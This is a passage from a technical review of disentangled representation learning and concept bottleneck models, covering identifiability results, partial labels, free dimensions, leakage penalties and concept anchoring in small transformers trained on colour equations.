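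To test whether this matters, Simon and colleagues kept the rest of the model the same but let the encoder's ranges depend on each other flexibly. On a common disentanglement score that runs from 0 to 1, the average fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites, a set of simple white shapes. Four other scores also fell. The standard model's results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.30 on Shapes3D, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop that was consistent across scores and datasets. The result doesn't explain the correlation in Shu and colleagues' 864 models, because those were generative adversarial networks, which learn by trying to fool a second network and have no such encoder during training.

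Simon and colleagues also prove that all the factors can be recovered without labels, apart from their order and scale, under two main conditions and some technical ones about smoothness. The main conditions are that each factor acts on the data in a direction orthogonal to the others, and that every combination of factor values is possible. The factors may still be correlated.

This is compatible with the impossibility result, although they present it as a challenge, because orthogonality is the kind of built-in assumption that Locatello and colleagues said was necessary. Orthogonality excludes Shu and colleagues' rotating disc, because turning the labelled dimension moves the data partly in the same direction as one of the free dimensions does. The sign-flip decoder satisfies orthogonality everywhere except at the jump, and only the smoothness requirement excludes it.

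Real factors may not be orthogonal. Moving a heart to the right brightens pixels along its right edge and darkens them along its left edge. Enlarging it about its centre brightens both edges equally, so the products of the two changes at each pixel cancel when summed, and the two factors are orthogonal. But a heart isn't symmetrical from top to bottom, so the products for size and vertical position generally won't cancel exactly. If the true factors aren't orthogonal, a network with a strong bias towards orthogonal directions may learn directions that don't match them.

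Simon and colleagues tested the theorem most closely on artificial data with three, six or nine factors, designed to meet its conditions. Models with a penalty for non-orthogonal directions often recovered the factors almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were correlated, while models without it consistently failed.

### Two labelled factors out of many

The largest experiment on partial labels, now several years old, is the few-labels study by Locatello and colleagues. They trained more than 52,000 models to compare two ways of using a small set of labels. One is to train many models without labels and use the labels only to choose the best model. The other is to add the labels to the training loss. They repeated the comparison with four kinds of labels on four image sets.

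The table shows how often adding the labels to training gave the better result, across randomly chosen disentanglement scores and image sets. 50% means the two uses were equally good.

| Labels on 100 images | Training on the labels won |
|---|---|
| All factors, exact | 70.5% |
| All factors, 10% of values random | 67.5% |
| All factors, rounded to at most five values | 64.8% |
| Two randomly chosen factors only | 50.0% |

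Errors and rounding in the labels made little difference, but leaving out factors removed the whole advantage. With 1,000 labelled images, training on two factors won 62.6% of the time. Locatello and colleagues advise developers to label more factors roughly instead of fewer precisely. This fits the theory, since rough labels on every factor constrain the whole representation, while exact labels on two factors leave the rest to inductive bias.

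Both approaches used the labels, so the 50.0% does not mean that labelling two factors was useless. Choosing among finished models worked fairly well even with only two factors labelled. The scores are also a poor fit for the question. Locatello and colleagues remark that standard disentanglement scores measure how well a model separates all the factors, and that it isn't clear how to adapt them when the goal is to separate only some. A model could isolate its two labelled factors perfectly and still score low because it mixed up the others. The study is therefore better evidence about the unlabelled factors than about the labelled ones, and the evidence is that labelling two factors did little to separate the rest.

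### What the observed factors reveal about the others

More recently, theorists have studied what a developer can recover about the hidden factors given some information about the data. They call a factor identifiable if every model that perfectly fits the data represents it in the same way, apart from harmless differences such as scale.

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, assume that each picture has a class label such as "shark" or "turtle". Some concepts, such as having a shell, depend on the class, while background concepts, such as lighting and water temperature, don't. Their main theorem is that if the classes differ enough in their concepts, the class-related concepts are identifiable one by one, but the background concepts only as a block. The model can separate this block from everything else, but may mix lighting and temperature within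 it in any invertible way. Separating lighting from temperature requires a further assumption about which concepts affect which parts of the picture.

This would improve on Shu and colleagues' result by stopping a class-related dimension from changing the lighting. To prove it, Zheng and colleagues need a condition that excludes codes like the sign flip. Roughly, any event that doesn't concern the background concepts alone must be more likely in some classes than in others. As printed, this condition seems impossible to satisfy. Suppose lighting is independent of the animal's size and has the same bell curve in every class. Then the event that the animal is large and the lighting is brighter than average, or the animal is small and the lighting is dimmer than average, has probability one half in every class, however much animal size differs between classes. A similar event exists for any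 continuous background concept, so it is unclear which data the theorem covers.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the case of a few labelled dimensions, because it assumes some true factors are observed directly. Its example is a robot arm filmed by a camera, where software can read some joint angles from the images but not the forces on the arm. The paper proves that the hidden factors are then identifiable in groups, although the factors within a group may remain mixed.

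The proof relies on strong assumptions. The developer must know which factors influence which. The process that turns factors into data must preserve volume, meaning that it may bend and fold the space of factors but not stretch or compress it overall. Most important, the observed factors must change the distribution of the hidden ones, so labels on one factor help to identify others only when the factors are related. If size and colour are independent, as in the sign-flip example, every size comes with the same mix of colours, and size labels identify nothing about colour.

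The observed factor must also take enough different values. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) requires at least $2n+1$ values to separate a group of $n$ hidden factors. A yes-or-no label has two, which is too few even for one hidden factor.

Kim and colleagues find that using more observed factors can make the separation worse, which the other results don't suggest. Suppose two independent forces push on a joint, and a camera shows how far it moved. If the joint moved a long way and one force was weak, the other must have been strong. Conditioning on the joint's movement makes the forces dependent, so the method can recover them only as a group. Kim and colleagues therefore search the subsets of observed factors for the one that splits the hidden factors into the most groups. In one of their examples, the best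 subset contains only one of the two observed factors.

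## Whether free dimensions take up the concepts nobody labelled

The theorems on partly observed factors guarantee, at best, that a model can recover the hidden factors in groups. Developers who add free dimensions to a concept bottleneck often hope that these will also keep unlabelled concepts out of the labelled dimensions. If the dimension for wing colour carries information about beak shape only because the model has nowhere else to put it, a spare dimension should take up that information and leave the first dimension to encode wing colour alone. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, give roughly this explanation for their model's better concept predictions.

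Critics expect the unlabelled concept, beak shape, to still leak into the labelled dimension, and wing colour to spread into the free ones. The extra node in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment did not reliably represent the missing concept. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) warn that an unconstrained path bypassing the concepts improves accuracy but introduces leakage.

The hope is for three results that can occur separately. The labelled dimensions may contain less information about other concepts than before. The free dimensions may lose the labelled concepts, so that no second copy of wing colour remains when an expert corrects the first. Each free dimension may also come to represent a single concept that a person could name. A model could achieve the first two results and still spread beak shape over twenty free dimensions, mixed with leg colour and background.

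### Unsupervised concepts beside the labelled ones

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* presents Sawada and Nakamura's design as a remedy for leakage, but their own stated reason was accuracy. A bottleneck with 112 labelled concepts has only 112 dimensions, and they wanted more. They give every dimension $c_i(x)$, labelled or free, a weight $\theta_i(x)$ that another part of the network computes from the image. The answer is the weighted sum $\sum_i \theta_i(x)\,c_i(x)$, and the loss is

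$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{concept}} + \alpha L_{\text{dis}} + \beta L_{\theta}.$$

The term $L_{\text{dis}}$ trains a discriminator, a small network that receives the concept dimensions and features from an earlier layer and predicts whether both come from the same image. It can succeed only if the concept dimensions contain information about the image, so it serves the same purpose as an autoencoder's decoder with less computation. The term $L_\theta$ penalises weights that change quickly as the input changes. Without it, the weights alone could determine the output while the concepts stayed constant. For each bird photograph, the model also keeps the largest half of the free dimensions and sets the rest to zero. No term in the loss discourages a free dimension from copying a labelled one, or a labelled dimension from holding extra information.

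The additional dimensions improved accuracy. The error on bird species was 19.9% for an ordinary joint bottleneck, 18.3% with 16 free dimensions and 17.7% with 144, close to the 17.5% that Koh and colleagues measured for an unrestricted network. The error on the labelled concepts fell from 0.031 to 0.028. Sawada and Nakamura credit the larger bottleneck with disentangling labelled concepts from unlabelled ones. But a concept dimension can become more accurate and still leak, and they did not measure leakage. The survey's comparison of architectures doesn't describe the model as preventing leakage.

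One experiment tested whether free dimensions recover missing concepts by removing the labels of randomly chosen concepts and adding one free dimension for each, which kept the total at 112. The measure was the highest squared correlation between each original concept and any single dimension, averaged over all the original concepts. This average should have stayed level if the free dimensions had picked up the removed concepts. It fell about as fast as in an ordinary bottleneck that lost those concepts and gained no free dimensions, while the error on species hardly changed. The free dimensions evidently supplied what the task needed without reproducing the concepts that people had named. Several free dimensions might still have encoded a removed concept jointly, which this test can't detect.

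A second experiment, on images from a car's camera, used 21 labelled concepts and nine free dimensions. Saliency maps for the labelled concepts highlighted sensible places, such as the traffic light for "traffic light is red". But one free dimension responded to a mix of traffic signs, signals and the cars ahead. Sawada and Nakamura call such dimensions entangled and regard separating them as an open problem. The labelled concepts' maps also depended on the underlying image network, and they no longer matched the concepts' names when a general image classifier replaced the object detector, so the free dimensions can't explain why the original maps were sensible.

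### A side channel that the user can switch off

Havasi and colleagues start from hard concepts, which prevent leakage but lose accuracy when the concept set is incomplete. They add a side channel of $L$ unlabelled concepts $z$, each also 0 or 1, and train the model to maximise

$$\log p(c \mid x) + \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\big[p(y \mid c, z)\big].$$

The first term rewards correct predictions of the labelled concepts. The second rewards free concepts that help predict the answer $y$ when the final predictor already has the true labelled concepts. A choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient, so the training procedure draws random samples of $z$ and makes the helpful ones more likely. At test time, the model draws many samples of all the concepts and averages the resulting answers.

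Havasi and colleagues trace part of the accuracy gap to another cause, which they treat separately. An ordinary concept predictor estimates each concept independently. Suppose it can't tell whether a blurred animal has fur or scales and gives each a probability of 0.5. Independent draws then produce an animal with both a quarter of the time and an animal with neither another quarter. Their alternative predicts concepts in sequence, each from the image and the concepts already drawn:

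$$\log p(c \mid x) = \sum_k \log p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \ldots, c_{k-1}).$$

Once the model has sampled "fur", it can give "scales" a probability of zero. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the side channel made hard bottlenecks more accurate without harming concept predictions or interventions. Predicting the concepts in sequence improved both concept accuracy and accuracy after interventions.

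In this design, the labelled concepts stay pure because their values are hard and the final predictor is trained on true concepts. The side channel lets the model keep them pure without losing much accuracy. A bottleneck with soft concepts and the same side channel would not have this protection against other information leaking into the labelled concepts.

The side channel can also be turned off. A small extra network learns to guess $z$ from the labelled concepts alone, and the final predictor can use these guesses instead of the values computed from the image. Its answer then depends only on concepts with names. Comparing the two modes provides an estimate of a completeness score,

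$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{I(Y; C)}{I(Y; C, X)},$$

the share of the available information about the answer that the labelled concepts contain. For the four species from earlier, with labels for wing colour but not beak shape, the score is one bit out of two, or 0.5. With the side channel off, the model can narrow the answer to two species and has to guess between them.

The score can't show what the free concepts mean. A free concept that repeated wing colour would change neither the numerator nor the denominator. The loss also doesn't favour beak shape over a code like the one in Verghese and colleagues' example, which stores the hidden factor only relative to the labelled one. Such a code identifies the species just as well once wing colour is known, but it doesn't correspond to any single property of the bird. Havasi and colleagues accept that free concepts may be uninterpretable, and suggest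 inspecting them and adding the interpretable ones to the labelled set.

### Removing the label from the free dimensions

A more direct way to separate the two groups is to penalise any information about the label in the free dimensions. The covariance penalty of Cheung and colleagues does this only for linear relationships. Klys, Snell and Zemel (2018), in *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders*, aim at the mutual information itself:

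$$I(C; z_F) = H(C) - H(C \mid z_F).$$

The data fix $H(C)$, the overall uncertainty about the label, so the free dimensions carry less information about the label only if knowing them leaves more uncertainty about it. A second network estimates this remaining uncertainty by learning to predict the label from the free dimensions, while the encoder learns to make those predictions as uncertain as possible. For a yes-or-no label, the encoder's penalty term is −0.33 when the second network is 90% sure and reaches its minimum of −0.69 at 50%. The method can remove only information that the second network can detect.

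Each label also gets a two-dimensional subspace instead of a single number. Faces without glasses should form a tight cluster at the origin of the glasses subspace, and faces with glasses a wider cloud around the point (3, 3). The extra room is for details of the frames, which the decoder needs in order to draw them. The label records only whether someone wears glasses, and the penalty discourages the free dimensions from storing details that would reveal the glasses.

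After training, moving through the subspace for glasses produced sunglasses with different rims and styles, and moving through the subspace for facial hair produced moustaches and beards of varying thickness. These details had no labels, but they ended up in the labelled subspaces because they occur only when the labelled attribute is present. The subspaces were therefore not pure, but the extra details they captured are useful for editing photographs.

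To compare designs, Klys and colleagues changed an attribute in each image and checked whether a separate classifier recognised the new one.

| Model | Facial expression | Glasses | Facial hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label given as one number, no penalty | 63.0% | 96.0% | 88.9% |
| Label given as one number, with penalty | 62.3% | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| Subspace for each label, with penalty | 76.2% | 99.6% | 97.8% |

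The paper notes that the penalty alone made no improvement, so the subspace seems to account for most of the gain. It does not report a model with the subspace but without the penalty, which would show whether the penalty contributes anything once the label has a subspace.

The evidence that the free dimensions no longer contain label information is mostly visual. In a toy dataset, a sheet of points rolled into a spiral, the two classes overlap when plotted by the free dimensions and separate when plotted by the labelled ones. In the photographs, one style of glasses or beard looks the same on different faces, which suggests that the free dimensions hold identity and the labelled ones hold the attribute. Training a new classifier on the free dimensions afterwards would be a stricter test, because it might detect label information that the encoder had learned to store in a form the second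 network couldn't detect.

### Removing everything else from the labelled dimensions

Almudévar and colleagues apply the pressure from the other side. Their minimal concept bottleneck adds a term that limits what each labelled dimension $z_j$ can hold beyond its own concept $c_j$. The quantity they want to reduce is $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information about the image that remains in the dimension once the concept is known. They derive an upper bound which, in their set-up, amounts to a squared distance:

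$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta \sum_j L_{\text{concept},j} + \gamma \sum_j \lVert z_j - g(c_j) \rVert^2.$$

For a yes-or-no concept, the target $g(c_j)$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Any deviation from the target adds a penalty, so the model can no longer freely encode information in small differences between correct predictions.

They tested the term at three strengths on tasks whose labelled concepts did not determine the answer. In the table, "leak" is their earlier measure of what share of the uncertainty about unlabelled, task-related properties the bottleneck removes. The task in Shapes3D and in MPI3D, another image set with known factors, is to name an object's shape.

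| Model | MPI3D: leak | MPI3D: accuracy | Shapes3D: leak | Shapes3D: accuracy | Birds: leak | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.1% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

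On the two datasets with known factors, the strong penalty removed the measured leak completely, and accuracy fell to about what the labelled concepts alone allow. On photographs, the penalty reduced the leak less, by about a third for birds and only from 18.5% to 17.6% for the small images in CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for varied images. Properties that the task didn't need disappeared even under the weak penalty, since nothing in the loss rewarded keeping them.

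The result with the weak penalty on Shapes3D is a reason to distrust the measure. Only 2.5% of the uncertainty about floor and wall colour leaked, yet the model still named every shape correctly, about 70 percentage points more often than the concepts alone would allow. The labelled dimensions must have carried the shape itself, which the measure misses because it covers only the floor and walls.

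These models had no free dimensions, so the information pushed out of the labelled dimensions was lost. For future work, Almudévar and colleagues propose adding a free dimension to hold it. That design would be the most likely to make free dimensions take up unlabelled concepts, because the penalty would push those concepts out of the labelled dimensions and the task would reward the model for keeping them elsewhere. It would still need a second penalty, like that of Klys and colleagues, to keep labelled concepts out of the free dimensions.

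### What correlated concepts make impossible

Such penalties can keep a free dimension from encoding a hidden concept that is correlated with a labelled one. In the earlier example, 80% of large hearts are red, 80% of small hearts are blue, and only size has labels. The correlation between size and colour is 0.6. A free dimension that encoded colour would carry 0.28 bits of information about size, so a penalty on that information discourages the model from encoding colour there. The model could avoid the penalty by using the dimension to record whether a heart has the usual colour for its size. This is true of 80% of hearts in both groups, so it carries no information about size, yet combined with size it determines colour. But the dimension would not encode colour itself. Shrinking a large red heart while holding that dimension fixed would turn the heart blue, so the size dimension would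 not be restrictive.

Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, work out a similar conflict among the labelled dimensions themselves. They start with a representation that has one dimension for each measured variable and look for a linear transformation that makes each dimension correlate as strongly as possible with its own variable. The transformation is invertible, so it loses no information and only rearranges it. They consider four regimes:

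- The unconstrained regime lets the dimensions correlate with each other freely. Each dimension becomes the best linear prediction of its variable.
- The independent regime requires the dimensions to be uncorrelated, which makes them independent if the data are normally distributed.
- The intermediate regime moves gradually between these two as a setting $\lambda$ goes from 0 (independent) to 1 (unconstrained).
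- The exclusive regime requires each dimension to be uncorrelated with every variable except its own.

They prove that average correlation with the matching variables is always highest in the unconstrained regime, followed by the intermediate, the independent and the exclusive, with ties when there is nothing to trade. If two variables have a correlation of $\rho$ and the representation encodes both perfectly, their formulas simplify to

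$$1, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{1+\rho}+\sqrt{1-\rho}}{2}, \qquad \sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

for the unconstrained, independent and exclusive regimes. The table applies their formulas to size and colour, with $\rho = 0.6$ and both variables measured.

| Regime | Correlation with own variable | Correlation with the other variable | Correlation between the two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
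| Intermediate, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Independent | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Exclusive | 0.80 | 0 | −0.60 |

In the top row, the size dimension equals true size, so its correlation of 0.60 with colour is the true correlation between size and colour, not leakage. Each constraint in the rows below makes this perfect dimension worse. Concept whitening imposes the independent regime, so it has this effect wherever concepts are correlated. The exclusive regime keeps only the part of size that colour can't predict, and the size and colour dimensions end up negatively correlated. With $\rho = 0.9$, a dimension's correlation with its own variable drops to 0.85 under independence and 0.44 under exclusivity.

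Exclusivity is sometimes impossible. One of Łazęcka and Szczurek's simulations has five variables, each with a correlation of −0.25 with every other, as when each patient belongs to one of five equally common categories. Any four of them determine the fifth, so no dimension can correlate with one and be uncorrelated with the rest. Elsewhere the results matched the predicted order, including in the representations of three large pretrained image models, where the measured variables were 20 kinds of animal.

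Their simulations also include five free dimensions alongside the five tied to measured variables. But the transformations leave the free dimensions unchanged, and the disentanglement scores exclude them, so the study shows what the labelled dimensions lose through separation but not where the unlabelled concepts are encoded.

The same kind of calculation limits how closely a free dimension can match a hidden concept. If colour is hidden and a free dimension must be uncorrelated with size, that dimension's correlation with colour can't exceed 0.8. If it must be fully independent of size, the limit for these hearts is about 0.63. So if the free dimensions must carry no information about a labelled concept, none of them can exactly represent a hidden concept correlated with it.

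### The experiment that would settle it

The remedies have produced evidence on different parts of the hope:

| Remedy | Labelled dimensions became purer | Free dimensions lost the labelled concepts | Free dimensions became individually interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised concepts (Sawada and Nakamura) | Not tested; their accuracy improved | Not tested | Tested in two limited ways, with poor results |
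| Side channel (Havasi and colleagues) | Yes, because the concepts are hard | The loss doesn't require it | Not guaranteed, as they acknowledge |
| Penalty on label information (Klys and colleagues) | No; the labelled subspaces collect related details by design | Plots and edited images suggest it; no probe | Not tested |
| Penalty on extra information (Almudévar and colleagues) | Yes with known factors, partly in photographs | No free dimensions | No free dimensions |

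A decisive experiment would extend Sawada and Nakamura's hidden-concept test. Researchers would take data labelled with many concepts, train on some of the labels, and keep the rest for evaluation. They would vary the number of free dimensions from none to several times the number of hidden concepts, and train perhaps 20 networks from different random seeds at each size. The task would have to depend on the hidden concepts, since a classifier could otherwise discard them without losing accuracy. Repeating the series with and without the two penalties, and with correlated and uncorrelated concepts, would show which conditions affect whether free dimensions take up the hidden concepts.

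A purity test would measure how much information each labelled dimension carries about the hidden concepts and the final answer, beyond what its true label carries. It would include the final answer because of what happened on Shapes3D. Probes would then test whether the free dimensions encode the labelled concepts, again allowing for any real correlation between concepts.

Measuring interpretability takes more care because the order and sign of free dimensions are arbitrary. A hidden concept may be in dimension 3 of one network and in dimension 7, with its sign reversed, in another. Researchers would have to match dimensions by how they respond to the same images and ignore the sign, which would also avoid the ambiguity in Mahinpei and colleagues' test of a free node. They should choose the best match on one set of images and score it on another, because among 500 free dimensions some will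 fit any concept by luck. A random rotation of the free dimensions is a useful baseline because it keeps all their information but mixes it across dimensions.

The optimists would be right if the labelled dimensions lost their extra information once there was a free dimension for every hidden concept, and if each one had a single matching dimension in nearly every network. The critics would be right if the labelled dimensions kept that information and the free ones still held copies of labelled concepts. The theory of partial labels makes a third outcome plausible, in which probes find every hidden concept somewhere in the free dimensions, but the original dimensions match the concepts no better than randomly rotated ones do.

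## Whether the anchor creates the order around it or the data already contain it

An anchor might do little more than rotate the representation, which changes what each dimension contains but not the distances between concepts. Fraser and Wielopolski found orange and yellow close to the direction they had chosen for red. The cause could have been the red labels, the other loss terms, or a similarity the network would have learned anyway.

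Colour autoencoders are poorly suited to testing whether the anchor creates the order around it, because their inputs already place orange close to red. According to *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, the colours in the project's first network spread out into something like a cube around step 200 of 10,000 and formed a sphere only thousands of steps later.

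### A network that never receives a colour

In a harder test, Fraser (2026), in *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, trained small transformers to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple". There are 216 colours, made from six levels each of red, green and blue. Each colour is one token, an arbitrary symbol that carries no information about the colour. The network has four layers, and each layer updates a vector of 64 numbers for every token, which is rescaled to length one.

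Before adding an anchor, he looked for the colour cube in these states. He fitted a linear probe to all the colours but one, used it to estimate the red, green and blue values of the missing colour, and repeated this for every colour. The estimates reproduced the cube. Although the symbols don't contain the cube's geometry, the equations do, because the right answer to each one depends on where its colours lie in the cube.

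Ordinary text contains similar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why language models place the months on a circle. How often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, and the researchers prove that this symmetry produces the circle in word-embedding models. At moderate embedding sizes, the circle persisted even when the data had no sentences that mention two months. The researchers attribute this to a hidden variable that influences the statistics. For months, it could be the time of year, which also affects how often people write about snow or harvests.

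Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, found that the geometry of numbers and months in OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, forms long before the model can compute which month comes three months after March. An anchor for one month would therefore act on a circle that the model learns from text even without the anchor.

However, a network may not organise concepts as a person would. Fraser also trained a network on both colour names and hex codes, such as "#f00" for red, without mixing the two in one equation. It learned both tasks but represented the two vocabularies differently, and did not store names and codes for the same colour together. The two vocabularies stayed separate even in a version of the network that could mix colours from both.

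### What the anchor moved

Fraser then anchored red in the states of the transformer. He labelled whole equations rather than single tokens, because a developer is more likely to know that a paragraph concerns protein synthesis than which words carry that meaning. At first, only the first colour in an equation could trigger the label. As in the autoencoders, pure red did so only 8% of the time, and similar colours less often. About 0.12% of the training lines had a label. Pure red accounted for 31% of these and the ten reddest colours for 85%, so some of red's closest neighbours were labelled too.

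The anchor term pulled equally on every token in a labelled equation. Red moved to its assigned direction, but the whole colour cube also drifted towards that direction. In equations that began with red, the states of the plus sign, the equals sign and the second colour also pointed towards the anchor.

The labelling scheme probably explains much of the drift. In a labelled equation such as "red + blue = purple", the loss also affects the state for blue, and the network uses the same symbol for blue in all the other equations.

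Fraser tested two remedies, separately and together. One restored the repelling term that had cleared red's axis in the autoencoders, and the other limited the anchor's pull to the first colour in the equation. Both reduced the drift, the second more than the first, and combining them reduced it somewhat further. The repelling term can favour red because it acts on every line, labelled or not, and labels are much more common on lines where red comes first (8%) than on lines with a plus sign (0.12%). The anchor can therefore outweigh the repulsion for red but not for the plus sign.

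In ordinary text, nobody knows which token carries the concept. He therefore replaced the average over positions with a soft minimum, which concentrates the pull on the tokens already closest to the anchor. If $d_i = 1 - h_i \cdot v$ is the distance of token $i$'s state $h_i$ from the anchor direction $v$, a soft minimum over $n$ tokens is

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} e^{-\beta d_i}\Big),$$

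and token $i$ receives a share of the pull proportional to $e^{-\beta d_i}$. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the red token is at distance 0.4 and the other four tokens are at distance 1. With $\beta = 10$, red receives 99% of the pull. With $\beta = 2$, it receives 45%, compared with 20% under a plain average.

Soft-minimum pooling confined most of the pull to the red token. When Fraser let either colour in the equation trigger the label, the pull still went to whichever was red, and red stood out from the other colours as clearly as when he specified its position. Only the softest pooling he tried gave graded results in every run, with reddish colours partly aligned and the rest almost at right angles.

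Every anchored version answered equations with an accuracy within 0.02 of the baseline's. Linear probes still recovered the cube about as well as before, although that comparison is noisy. Fraser also found that he could drop the hand-set schedule for the anchor but not the one for the repelling term, because the grading disappeared under a constant repulsion with the same total strength.

As of his latest progress report, he had not yet tried to suppress or delete the anchored red. But he had returned to the autoencoders, where the results of deletion varied widely from seed to seed, and fixed this by choosing in advance what should replace the deleted concept.

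### Rotation, drift and changed distances

"Clustering around an anchor" can describe three different effects. The anchor may rotate a geometry that the network would have learned anyway, so that red lies on the chosen axis and orange lies near that axis because it was already close to red. It may move every concept towards itself. Or it may change the distances between concepts that have no labels, for example by bringing blue closer to green. Only the third effect would show that labelling one concept reorganises the others.

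A table of cosines can distinguish the two possibilities. The numbers below are invented. Before training with an anchor, all four colours are at right angles to the chosen axis $v$, and red and orange each have a cosine of 0.1 with both blue and green. The drift changes each state $h$ to $0.8h + 0.6v$, so a cosine of $s$ becomes $0.64s + 0.36$.

| Cosine between | No anchor | Rotation | General drift | Rotation and changed distances |
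|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and the anchor direction | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Orange and the anchor direction | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Blue and the anchor direction | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Red and orange | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Red and blue | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Blue and green | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The top three rows alone can show the drift but can't distinguish a rotation from a change in distances. Most of the transformer results have the same limitation, because they record how far each colour points along the anchor direction. The linear probes don't resolve this, because they can compensate for stretching and may recover the cube equally well after the distances have changed.

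The baseline has a similar weakness, because the first axis has no special meaning in the networks without an anchor. Every colour in those networks was almost at right angles to that axis, as chance predicts. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125, in magnitude. A fairer baseline would be each colour's cosine with red's own state. If orange is as close to red in those networks as it is to the anchor in an anchored network, rotation is enough to explain the grading.

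Hong and colleagues use a measure that could help, called linear CKA. For two tables of states $H$ and $F$ with one row per concept, it is

$$\text{CKA}(H,F) = \frac{\langle K_H, K_F\rangle}{\lVert K_H\rVert\,\lVert K_F\rVert}, \qquad K_H = C H H^{\top} C,$$

where $C$ subtracts the average state, and $K_F$ is defined in the same way. The result is 1 when the two arrangements have the same shape, whatever their position, rotation or overall size. Compared with the network without an anchor, both the rotation and the drift in the table score exactly 1. The version with changed distances scores 0.96. CKA therefore detects the effect in dispute, but a large change to one pair can lower it only slightly, and it misses a uniform drift entirely. Researchers would need to report it together with the cosines.

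*Experiment 2.8* gives some reason to expect distances to change in small networks, because clearing the area opposite red pushed many colours into red's half of a four-dimensional sphere. Reserving one of 64 directions should displace much less, but the transformer results do not yet include the distances needed to confirm this.

### Related factors can merge without any anchor

A concept can also lie near an anchored one because the two usually occur together. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models on images with two deliberately correlated factors. In one version of Shapes3D, large objects tended to appear at one end of the range of viewing angles and small objects at the other.

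When size and angle were strongly correlated, the unsupervised models typically spread them over the same two dimensions. Moving along one dimension changed size and angle together as they usually vary in the data, while moving along the other changed them against that pattern. The researchers scored how hard the two factors were to separate. Higher scores mean more mixing, and the score rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38 with the strongest correlation, while the median for uncorrelated pairs stayed at about 0.09. The effect was weaker in two other image sets, where the scores rose from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

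A variational autoencoder mixes correlated factors because its prior makes the dimensions independent. Suppose size $s$ and angle $a$ are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. Then $u = (s+a)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (s-a)/\sqrt2$ are independent, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. A model that encodes $u$ and $v$, suitably rescaled, can match both the prior and the data. A model with one dimension for size and another for angle would fit the data worse, because it would generate combinations that almost never occur. Träuble and colleagues prove more generally that if the true factors are correlated and the prior is independent, a model can fit the data perfectly only if its dimensions mix the factors.

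Suppose a developer anchors "large object" in a model whose training data mostly show large objects from one end of the range of viewing angles. Examples from that end would gather near the anchor, although no label mentioned the angle. This grouping would mostly reflect the correlation in the data, even though it would look as if the anchor had organised a related concept. Testing on examples that break the correlation, such as large objects seen from the opposite end, would show whether the model can still distinguish size from angle.

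Träuble and colleagues took a model trained on data in which two factors were strongly correlated and tested it on combinations of those factors that were absent from training. The model could reconstruct these combinations, and their positions in the latent space extended the pattern of the familiar ones. The two factors shared dimensions, but the representation still distinguished them.

This is why a few labels could separate them. In trained models, the researchers found the two mixed dimensions and fit a linear regression from them to size and angle, using 100 images labeled with both factors. Replacing the two dimensions with the regression's predictions lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels it fell only to 0.15, still above the 0.07 for uncorrelated pairs. The encoder did not change, so the labels added no information to the representation and were used only to recombine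 what it already contained.

The linear correction sometimes failed, for instance when a factor was a category without a natural order. Supervision during training worked better. Models trained on pairs of images that differed in just one factor often separated the factors perfectly, even though the correlation was still in the data.

These results suggest that labels can do more than rotate an existing geometry, but only if they help distinguish the related factors. Labels for both factors do this, and so do the pairs, but an anchor on "large" alone doesn't, because in correlated data most of the examples it attracts also share a viewing angle.

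### Controls that would decide

The most basic control is to train matched networks without an anchor, each with the same initial weights and the same training data in the same order as an anchored network. *Experiment 1.8* compared combinations of loss terms in the autoencoder, but with only one network per combination. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the other terms, researchers would need networks with neither the anchor nor the repelling term, with each alone, and with both. They could then compare the distances between colours that rarely or never had a label.

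They would also need to know how much those distances vary for other reasons. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) mapped the angles between concepts in small networks trained on SCAN, a dataset of simple commands. The pattern changed with the width of the network and with the share of the data used for training, which ranged from 4% to 64%. Different random seeds may change it too. A difference between anchored and un-anchored networks can be attributed to the anchor only if it is larger than the difference between two un-anchored ones. The code for the transformer experiments is public in the *SCA2* repository, so other researchers could make this comparison.

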